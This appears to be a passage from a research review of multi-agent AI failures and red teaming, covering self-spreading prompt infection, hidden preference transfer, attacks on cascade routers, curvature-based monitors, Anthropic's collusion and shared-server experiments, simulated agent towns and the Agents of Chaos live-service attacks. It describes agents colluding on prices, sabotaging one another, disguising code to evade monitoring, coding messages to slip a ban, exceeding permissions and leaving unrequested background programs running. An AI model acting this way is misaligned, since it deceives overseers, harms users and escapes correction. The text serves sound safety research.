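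The protection worked differently in the two studies, though. Two debaters can reach separate answers, so one may be right when the other is wrong. The direct link in the 2026 study carried another copy of the same worker's evidence, which protects against damage to the evidence in transit but not against the worker's own mistakes. The 2026 study also isolates the effect of layout better, because it ran the same tasks and models in each layout, while the six systems in the 2024 study also differed in their instructions, roles and number of agents.

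### Messages that copy themselves

Unlike a lost message, a self-spreading prompt can cause the same failure in the next agent, because each agent that accepts the prompt passes it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) called their version "Prompt Infection". A hostile instruction enters through outside content, such as a document, and agents repeat it to other agents. They tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in groups that shared all or only some of their messages and in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. The groups were vulnerable even when agents shared only some messages.

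In the same year, Gu and colleagues published *Agent Smith*, whose title claims that one image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". If each affected agent reached one new agent per round, the number of affected agents would double every round and pass a million after 20 rounds. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier attacks of this kind relied on memory that stored incoming text and images exactly. The software therefore copied the attack without anyone having to persuade the agents to copy it.

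Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested whether agents would spread an idea through ordinary conversation. To find effective messages, they had a language model write variants and kept those that spread best. In one test, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent was instructed to spread a belief and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as affected only if a language model judged that its final memory file clearly promoted the belief.

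A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale conservation, generally spread more easily. Some Gemini agents abandoned their work and altered start-up files so that the belief would persist, but only one of 20 trials involved an agent sending a command to the cloud service that hosted the sandbox.

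The coding test couldn't show whether a message would survive a long series of contacts, since the first agent could usually write to everybody. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore arranged brief meetings between pairs of agents and erased the conversation after each one, leaving only files. The system loaded one of these files into an agent's instructions whenever the agent started. The messages asked agents, for example, to advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files.

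Among agents that accepted a message, 88% saved it in the start-up file and passed it on successfully in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and succeeded in only 17%, usually because they failed to mention it the next time they met another agent. The average was

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50,

so R would exceed 1 if each affected agent met more than two fresh agents. If agents could not edit their start-up files, and all behaved like those that saved the message elsewhere, they would need about six meetings. This estimate applies to messages selected for their ability to spread on fairly susceptible models, but it shows how much one editable file can matter.

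Beliefs changed as agents retold them. One message began as a claim about American technological dominance and turned into concern for the hardware and operating system the agents ran on. Agents kept passing on the altered version, so a tester who searched only for the original idea would have wrongly concluded that the spread had stopped.

The spread was easy to stop in these experiments. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded affected ones to delete the message, and agents with work to do often failed to pass it on. The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, but their usual method failed to produce a message that spread there. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts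 to spread such messages, but none was very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

That conclusion seems fair for the models and settings tested, but newer or more capable models are not always safer. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy belief, yet it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that requested an action. In the Moltbook imitation, the researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash with an installation script that overwrote the start-up file. Once an agent ran the script, it completed the infection without further persuasion, much as shared memory had done in the attacks of 2024, so a warning helps only if it stops the agent from running the script.

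### Influence without an explicit message

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied an effect that would be harder for a filter to catch than messages that promote AI supremacy or ask agents to delete files. Language models can have associations that make no sense to people. For example, telling one model to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

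The main experiment used six agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those that shifted the model's answers most. They then told the first agent to love one of the numbers and to spread this preference along a chain. In a second layout, replies also travelled back to the start. Afterwards, they asked each agent 200 times about its favourite animal and averaged the results over 20 conversations. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

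In the one-way chain, the number with the strongest effect made "lion" answers 1,386 times as common in the first agent and 9.4 times as common in the sixth. Averaged over ten selected numbers, the increases were 427-fold in the first agent and 3.1-fold in the sixth. Random numbers also made these answers more common, but by less.

The ratios make the effect on the last agent sound larger than it was. No answer can occur more than 100% of the time, so a 1,386-fold increase implies a starting rate below 0.08%. Even after a 9.4-fold increase, the sixth agent would have named the lion in less than 1% of its answers. Weckbecker and colleagues also report that some numbers could make later agents less truthful on a quiz about common misconceptions, which would matter more in practice than how often they name the lion.

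The associations are specific to each model. A different model might pass on the preference for 613 without linking the number to lions. This is another reason to use different models in a group, besides the risk of reviewers missing the same errors. A monitor could also easily check for an unusual interest in one number across six agents, which a filter for lions would miss.

### When a cheap model decides who answers

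In AI engineering, "cascade" can also mean a cost-saving design. A cheap model answers each question first, and a decision module, often another small language model, checks whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, the question goes to a stronger, more expensive model. FrugalGPT, an early system of this type, reported cost savings of up to 98.3% compared with always using the stronger model.

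Suppose that the cheap model costs 1 unit per question and the expensive one 20, and that a fifth of the questions need both. The average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.

If an attacker could make every question go to the expensive model, the cost would rise to 21. Enough of these questions could also slow the service for other customers. An attacker might instead make the decision module accept a bad answer, so the question would never reach the stronger model.

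In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (May 2026) described attacks meant to mislead the answering model and the decision module at the same time. They added text to a question, used an automatic search to adjust it, and tested the attacks on 33 arrangements of 12 model architectures. Accuracy fell by up to 84.6%, token use rose by up to 148.9% and running time rose by up to 108.9%. These maxima come from different tests, so they do not describe a typical attack. The threat also depends on access. Some attackers in the study could inspect the models and the decision rules, while others could only send questions and observe the replies.

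Sun and colleagues attacked the answering model and the decision module together because either one may compensate for an attack on the other. A tester who attacked them separately could see the system recover each time and wrongly conclude that it was safe, because the failure appears only when both go wrong on the same question. The same reasoning applies to testing pairs of faults in the wholesaler example.

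### Warning signs in messages and links

If a fault takes several steps to cause harm, a monitor might have time to interrupt it. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, a workshop paper by Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), proposes monitoring how agents influence one another as well as what each message contains.

The software first turns every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It gives a link between two agents more weight when their successive messages are similar and when the text seems fluent. Then it calculates a quantity called Ollivier–Ricci curvature for each link:

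κ = 1 − W/d.

Here d is the distance between the two agents. If you spread a kilogram of sand over one agent's contacts and another kilogram over the other agent's contacts, W is the smallest average distance you would have to move the first kilogram to match how the second is spread.

In a fully connected group of five, any two agents share three of their four contacts. With equal weights and neighbouring agents one step apart, a quarter of the sand has to move one step, so W is 0.25 and κ is 0.75. If a single link joins two fully connected groups of four, then under the same assumptions W for that link is 2 and κ is −1. High curvature therefore indicates many overlapping connections, perhaps an echo chamber, while negative curvature indicates a bottleneck that communication between the groups depends on.

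Neither is necessarily a problem, since a good team may also have many overlapping connections. The software therefore learns from normal runs how messages and curvature usually change together. It raises an alarm when the next step differs too much from its prediction, and can identify the links where the difference is largest.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs with 12 to 15 agents. They measured accuracy as the probability that a risky run gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attacks, the method scored 0.88 and gave warning an average of 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message. A method that used only the content of messages scored 0.71 and gave warning 5.8 rounds before. The researchers also induced failures without an attacker, for instance by limiting memory or delaying replies.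 For these, the method scored 0.83 and gave warning 3.4 rounds ahead, compared with 0.62 and 0.4 rounds for the content-only method.

The shorter warning times are hard to interpret. The researchers measured warning time up to the first openly harmful message, but they report no such messages in the runs without an attacker. The warning times for those runs must have a different endpoint, presumably the failure of the task.

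Real systems would also have far fewer risky runs than the test did. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and a monitor catches 8 of them but also flags 7% of normal runs. It would raise about 69 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be genuine. That may be acceptable if an alarm pauses a payment for a minute, but not if it shuts down the business.

### Failures that nobody injected

All of these experiments depend on somebody choosing the right faults. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) instead recorded groups of agents doing ordinary tasks and classified what went wrong. For the first version, expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 failure modes, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600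 annotated runs from seven frameworks.

Cemri and colleagues sort the 14 modes into three categories. Specification and design problems include agents that disregard their task or role, repeat completed steps or lose track of the conversation. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Verification problems include stopping too early and approving bad work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the three categories at about 42%, 37% and 21% of recorded failures, based on more than 200 runs. Because these are shares of recorded failures, a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agents will fail. Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and better coordination, but found these measures alone were not enough.

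A red team can use recordings to find failures it would not have thought to test. A tester who thinks mainly about attackers might never test what happens when an agent repeats a finished step or forgets to ask a question. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, covers attacks and hallucinations that fall mostly into the first two of Cemri's categories, with little on verification. A red team that tested only the same faults would largely miss verification failures, which make up a fifth of those recorded.

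Failures that occur without injected faults also reveal combinations of problems that are hard to plan. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of forecasting agents in which no agent had a planted fault. In one chain, the early stages supplied thin evidence, and the later stages turned it into a confident probability without checking it. In another group, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

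A recording of a failure is weak evidence about its cause. If a verifier approves a bad program, an annotator can label the mistake but can't tell whether a better verifier would have prevented the failure, since another agent might have caused it anyway. Researchers can answer this with an injection experiment, in which they repeat the task with and without the fault.

The choice of recordings can also mislead. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its classification only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. This is a reasonable way to find types of failure, but it leaves out runs in which the same problem did no harm. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, about one in ten runs with downstream effects still succeeded.

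The two methods work well in sequence. For example, the forecasting chain suggests a fault to inject, a tidy report with the important evidence missing. Recordings from a company's system can show how often agents produce such reports, and an experiment can measure what proportion lead to harm.

### Whether more agents or more links help

An extra link between agents can carry a backup copy of lost evidence, but it can also carry a hostile message to an agent that would otherwise not have received it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the direct link rescued many tasks. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, beliefs spread much less when the first agent could write to only one other agent instead of all five. This may be partly because the researchers had selected the messages for success in the fully connected group.

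The studies also measure success differently. Zhou and colleagues mainly count completed tasks, while Papadopoulos and colleagues count affected agents, and a group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one small set of tests by Zhou and colleagues, every flat run completed its task, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence. That evidence did not harm the task, but it could cause trouble if the agent saved it for later use.

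Huang and colleagues found that groups without a faulty member outscored a single agent by about five points. One faulty member could remove this advantage or make the group perform worse than a single agent. More discussion did not reliably help. After the researchers injected errors into a two-agent programming system, conversations that ended in a working program averaged 8.9 rounds, while unsuccessful ones averaged 11.6. The longer conversations probably reflect harder problems, but the additional rounds did not solve them. Adding an agent helps most when it has its own evidence and the decision-maker takes its view into account.

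A red team can test a proposed link by dropping a message and, separately, injecting a self-spreading one, with and without the link in place. If the link prevents many tasks from failing but raises R from 0.8 to 1.2, it may be worth adding in a group of four agents, where a hostile message can reach at most three others. In a group of 4,000, the same change could let one message reach more than a thousand agents.

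## Experiments in which groups of agents fail without an attacker

A group of agents can fail even when nobody sends a hostile message and each agent does roughly what it was built to do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on such failures by the company's Frontier Red Team. In most of them, several copies of one Claude model shared a task, a market or a machine. Habits that are harmless in one agent, such as frequently checking whether a slot is free, caused problems when many agents had them or when the agents reacted to one another.

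### Separate work and shared work

Groups did well when their members hardly depended on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and inside those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. If one agent in the group missed a flaw, the others could carry on.

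When agents write a computer game together, a change to shared code can break another agent's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes, known as pull requests, which the group then had to merge into the shared version. Eighty agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and eighty on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

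For these two models, the share of proposals that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. The number of pairs of agents whose work might conflict grows much faster than the group itself, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 3,160 among 80.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code. A tester who measured only merge rates would have wrongly concluded that the agents who avoided each other's files were coordinating. Giving the agents fixed roles or making one chief executive changed little, and all the games were bad.

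### Many agents, one decision

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time. Eighteen created a branch named "mvp-game-loop" (a branch is a separate line of work in the code). In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could have discussed their plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

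Anthropic calls the agents "low variance". They differ only in their model, their supporting software and the information in front of them, so agents that share all three tend to act alike.

The same tendency that produces duplicate branch names can also bring down a service. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

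One such program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 of them would make 2.4 million in about an hour. Asking often helps a single agent get its job in as soon as there is room. When all the agents do it, they flood the system, but each has a reason to continue because an agent that asks less often is likely to lose its turn to the others.

This resembles the earlier example of three reviewers with a shared blind spot, except that testing one agent might not reveal any mistake, because the harm depends on how many agents make the same choice at once. Something similar happened in repeated games of prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

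Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a resource, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Ordinary software handles crowded queues more simply, by making each program wait for a random and increasing time after every refusal. A red team could run the same workload with and without enforcing these waits and compare the number of completed jobs.

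### Prices that stay up

In a Bertrand pricing game, sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever charges least. If all the sellers pay the same wholesale price, competition should push the retail price down almost to that level. Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone paid a wholesale price of 10 and that a price war would hurt all of them. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

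Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

An invented example shows how this can happen without a conversation. Four sellers charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns

25 × (15 − 10) = 125.

An agent that cuts its price to 14 gets all the customers and earns 400 until the others notice and match the cut, after which each agent earns 100. An agent that expects the others to match it at once has no reason to cut its price. Each agent is doing its job of making a profit, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

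Equal prices do not prove collusion, since fierce competitors would also end up charging the same price. How far the price stays above 10 matters more, but Anthropic does not give that figure for the version without messages. The evidence for collusion is therefore stronger where agents wrote their agreement down.

Similar behaviour appears in other simulated markets. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Agents were told how to send messages and that they could stay silent, but all the models tested still formed cartels.

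Agents behaved worse in Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated market that developers have used in system cards. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds there after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training together with business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Training Claude to resist exploitation had apparently made it more inclined to exploit other agents. Developers can notice such side effects by running each new model in the same market, but they learn little from competing agents about how errors spread among cooperating ones.

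Markets can also work badly without any agreement between sellers. In 2025 Microsoft Research published Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which customers' agents collected offers from businesses' agents and chose among them. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Taking the first decent offer is reasonable for one busy shopper, but if most shoppers' agents do it, businesses gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all the offers for a few seconds and then showing them in random order, and a red team could check whether better businesses then win more often.

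### Too much trust and too little

Agents that rely on each other for information can fail by believing a false report or by ignoring a true one. Anthropic tested each failure separately.

To study false reports, it had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted "scouts" each described part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of route choices fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5.

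This is partly a fault-injection experiment because one agent was scripted to lie, but it reveals an ordinary weakness. The models took their colleagues' reports at face value, which saves time when the colleagues are honest, and they had trouble stopping when the evidence suggested that a colleague was lying.

To study neglected evidence, Anthropic used a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists developed for groups of people. For example, four interviewers might be choosing between two equally expensive candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. Each interviewer alone sees Ann ahead by three to one, but together they know four good things about Ben. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose Ann.

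Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents discussed choices like this about hiring, investments and property, then voted. In Mythos 5 groups, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. With 400 episodes, chance could move the 85% by about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

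If each of the four agents voted by coin toss, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). The lowest-scoring groups did worse than that because the evidence they shared favoured the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could evaluate the evidence once they had it. In research on people, members of such groups often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

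Telling gullible agents to be more sceptical would improve their results in the scout test but worsen them in the hidden-profile test. If an instruction cut the rate at which an agent accepts a lone colleague's claim from 80% to 40%, the agent would act on half as many lies, but it would also use half as many decisive facts that only one colleague knows. Telling agents to trust each other more would have the opposite effect.

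An agent could do better by distrusting contradicted claims more than unconfirmed ones. In the scout test, honest scouts contradict the liar about the same part of the world, whereas in the interview example nobody contradicts the good news about Ben, because the others haven't heard it. A clever liar, however, would stick to claims that nobody else can check, and the agent would then need the speaker's past record or independent evidence.

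Anthropic makes a similar point about human institutions. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome, but they also protect a lone witness. Reputation discourages lying over time. Agents that meet once and remember nothing have neither courts nor reputations to rely on. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so a model can learn to tell the cases apart to some extent without such institutions.

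Both tests matter when a team adds a defence. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge what they receive. Before doing the same, a team should check whether the instruction also makes agents dismiss another agent that is right.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs of four hours each.

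The agents entered a feedback loop because each repair broke another agent's work, and that agent then made its own repair. It is sensible for an agent to reinstall a missing program and, if the program keeps disappearing, to stop whatever is removing it. Developers want this persistence in an agent working alone.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

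Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Ending | What happened | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their access rights | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which mostly ended this way or without a settlement |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | Some runs |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stop or found another solution | Mythos 5, in 98% of runs |
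| No settlement | The conflict was still going on after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

In many of the runs that ended well, agents left apologies in files or in notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, later restored their access, and then reached a truce with them. A team that recorded only how these runs ended would miss the lockout, so it should also record how long the service was down and which accounts the agents disabled. Anthropic concludes that more capable agents are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

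Even a peaceful settlement can go against the users' wishes. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents conceded, which ended the conflict but abandoned the instructions of their users, who had not agreed to the contest.

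The experiment shows what models may do when they have broad access rights and receive contradictory orders. Such orders are realistic enough, since two managers who haven't spoken can easily issue them, but the experiment does not estimate how often a company's agents would work against each other. If only one agent had permission to install programs on the shared machine, the other two would have had to ask, unless they found a way around the restriction. A red team could run the test with and without this restriction.

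### Ten agents in a simulated town

Anthropic's experiments lasted hours. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, has run groups for more than two weeks. It describes the aim in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* as studying agents for long enough that effects compound and behaviour drifts. In the first run, which the company released in May 2026, five simulated towns had ten agents each, with the same rules and starting conditions. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* and Euronews (2026) report very different results after 15 days:

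| Model in the town | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No recorded violence |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes, and all ten agents dead within four days |
| A mixture | 352 crimes, with no further rise after seven agents had died |

Each model had only one town to itself, so chance may explain part of the differences. The mixed town's results are also hard to interpret because agents that died could no longer commit crimes. Its most interesting result is that Claude agents, which followed the rules in their own town, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. A developer who tested only groups of Claude agents would not have seen this.

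In September 2026, Emergence published a larger run with newer models. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns of ten agents over 16 days, seven each running on a single model and one on a mix. The town running on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day. According to Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, its agents had run out of energy after failing to cooperate. A group running on a different version of Grok had also collapsed early in a previous run, which makes the evidence somewhat better than a single collapse would.

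The researchers introduced phishing and misinformation into this run, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). In one case, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. That looks like a cascade that began with excessive trust. Emergence would have needed matching towns without the planted events to find out how much those events contributed.

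The agents developed a private vocabulary. Those running on GPT-5.5, for example, used "clean null" for a confirmed absence of a signal, and in the mixed town "cold read" meant an independent check. This vocabulary probably did not depend on the stressful events, because La Nación says that messages became hard to understand within the first days, and Actualno says that the researchers introduced the events after the towns had developed.

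Accounts differ on how many messages were unintelligible. La Nación gives peaks of nearly 55% of messages for Gemini, 50% for GPT and over 40% for Claude, and says the researchers could not understand them. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»* gives 40%, 35% and 30%. The Insider, which says it read the full report, explains that other language models judged the messages by estimating whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so the figures do not show how many messages people tried and failed to decipher.

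Each piece of shorthand may save the agents time, but if a person has to read the messages to notice a fault, the accumulated shorthand delays detection and can become a problem for the whole system. According to The Insider, Emergence's report also says that shared jargon is not in itself evidence of concealment. In an episode closer to concealment, La Nación reports that agents in the Claude town, forbidden by the researchers to contact the outside world, stopped using the word "contact" and continued their attempts in coded messages.

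As of September, outsiders could not check these claims. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) notes that Emergence had released its settings and interactive replays but not the full transcripts, and that neither run had been peer reviewed. Emergence also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it promotes mathematical safety proofs for agents as the remedy.

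### Whether a mixed group would do better

Anthropic's groups consisted mostly of copies of one model with similar instructions. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

How much variety among agents helps depends on how many of them must act alike to cause the failure. One seller that keeps undercutting the others can break a price cartel, but a few agents can crowd a queue even if the rest rarely use it. If 10 of 100 agents each ask for a slot 30 times a second and the other 90 each ask once a minute, the system still gets about 300 requests a second, almost all from the ten.

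The fight over the shared server began with different instructions, so it did not require similar agents. In a mixed group, a single aggressive agent with enough access could lock out the peaceful ones. Variety can even cause failures among agents that need a common convention, as when Hammond and colleagues combined models trained on American and Indian driving rules.

Evidence on groups that combine different models is limited and conflicting. Emergence's researchers suggested that mixing models could partly reduce the extremes, and Downes (2026) notes in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that agents used less jargon when different models took part. Claude, however, behaved worse in groups that included other models.

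Poor coordination is not specific to Claude. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four developers on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, where 3 to 20 agents with different abilities had to work together. The best model completed only 52.0% of the tasks. The agents failed to communicate, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. Most of the models were smaller or older than Anthropic's best, so the percentage may soon be out of date.

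Some companies will recreate the laboratory conditions anyway by running dozens of copies of one model with one set of instructions. A red team can measure how similar such agents are by giving them all the same open-ended choice and counting how often two of them match. In Anthropic's branch-name case, the 18 identical choices alone mean that a random pair of agents matched at least

(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35%

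of the time. A company whose agents match that often should take the results on conformity seriously. If they rarely match, it should still test its queues and access rights, where a few agents can do the damage.

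## Red teaming of agents running on live services

Most of the agents in these experiments exchanged messages only with each other. Agents in real use also receive messages from strangers, some of whom want to misuse them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had real email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers.

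### Six agents on two servers

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a ProtonMail account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a Discord server run by Chris Wendler, one of the researchers. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a colleague's server. Each agent's owner had set it up and could change its permissions. Most of the attackers were other people with no authority over the agent.

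Each agent could run any command on its machine and rewrite the text files that held its personality, operating rules and long-term memory. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a revised web version that this set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of the channels an agent reads.

The report contains sixteen numbered case studies, although the total is given as eleven in the abstract and ten in other passages. It lists the last five as failed attempts. In most cases a person prompted each step. The agents rarely started work on their own, and before a software upgrade on 10 February their scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can make agents do than of how far a fault would spread without human involvement.

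### From a shared document to expelled members

One attack gave an outsider lasting influence over Ash. Negev Taglicht, a researcher who did not own the agent, suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" together for managing the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where Taglicht could keep editing it.

Taglicht then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in a particular way, such as talking to certain users like a pirate. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash had to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When Taglicht asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. Taglicht reworded the text after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash sent another agent, Flux, six emails meant to manipulate it into shutting down.

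Next, Taglicht added a table of banned members, with a reason for each ban, and asked Ash to enforce it as the server's owner. Ash removed several people, including Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author. Days earlier, Wendler had told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, which may have made Taglicht's request more convincing.

When other agents, including Jarvis, asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules, although neither Taglicht nor the document had told it to. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. That seems too strong, because they do not report that Jarvis obeyed the document or that Flux shut down. The case shows one affected agent and two exposed ones, too few to estimate a reproduction number.

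Ash's memory file contained the same link before and after each edit, so inspecting the file alone would not have revealed the changes. A red team therefore has to check the documents an agent's memory links to as well as the memory itself. If Ash had saved an approved copy instead of a link, Taglicht's later edits would have had no effect.

Ash's refusals also offered less protection than they might seem to. If an agent refuses half of all requests, independently each time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

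1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

Taglicht's chances were probably better still, because each refusal helped to improve the next attempt.

### What passed between the agents

In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. In the first version of the report, Shapira and colleagues wrote that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version, which links to the conversation logs, reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February and that the agents then stopped their own relay jobs. The shorter figure is more credible, and it changes the result from a loop that ran until the owner intervened to one that the agents ended themselves.

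Agents could start programs that kept running after a conversation ended. When a researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and check that it stayed current, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the first two running.

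Flux also made a mistake without being attacked. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly so that the two copies could compare. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

Agents can pass on useful knowledge in the same way as bad instructions. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because the two machines were set up differently, but Mira reported the errors and Doug suggested another web address, which worked. According to the report's abstract, unsafe practices also spread between agents, but the direct evidence is mainly that Ash shared the constitution.

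The widest spread came from a false alarm in a test held after the two weeks had ended. Shapira pretended to be Wendler, told Ash that a named person was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and others. Only an unrelated suspension of its account stopped it from also posting the claim on Moltbook. According to a heading in the published logs, Ash contacted at least 52 agents. The claim may have gone no further than these direct contacts, since the report does not say whether any recipient repeated it.

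An impostor had deceived Ash before. An attacker first changed their display name to Wendler's in a channel where Ash had already refused them, and Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files, took a new name and gave the attacker administrative access.

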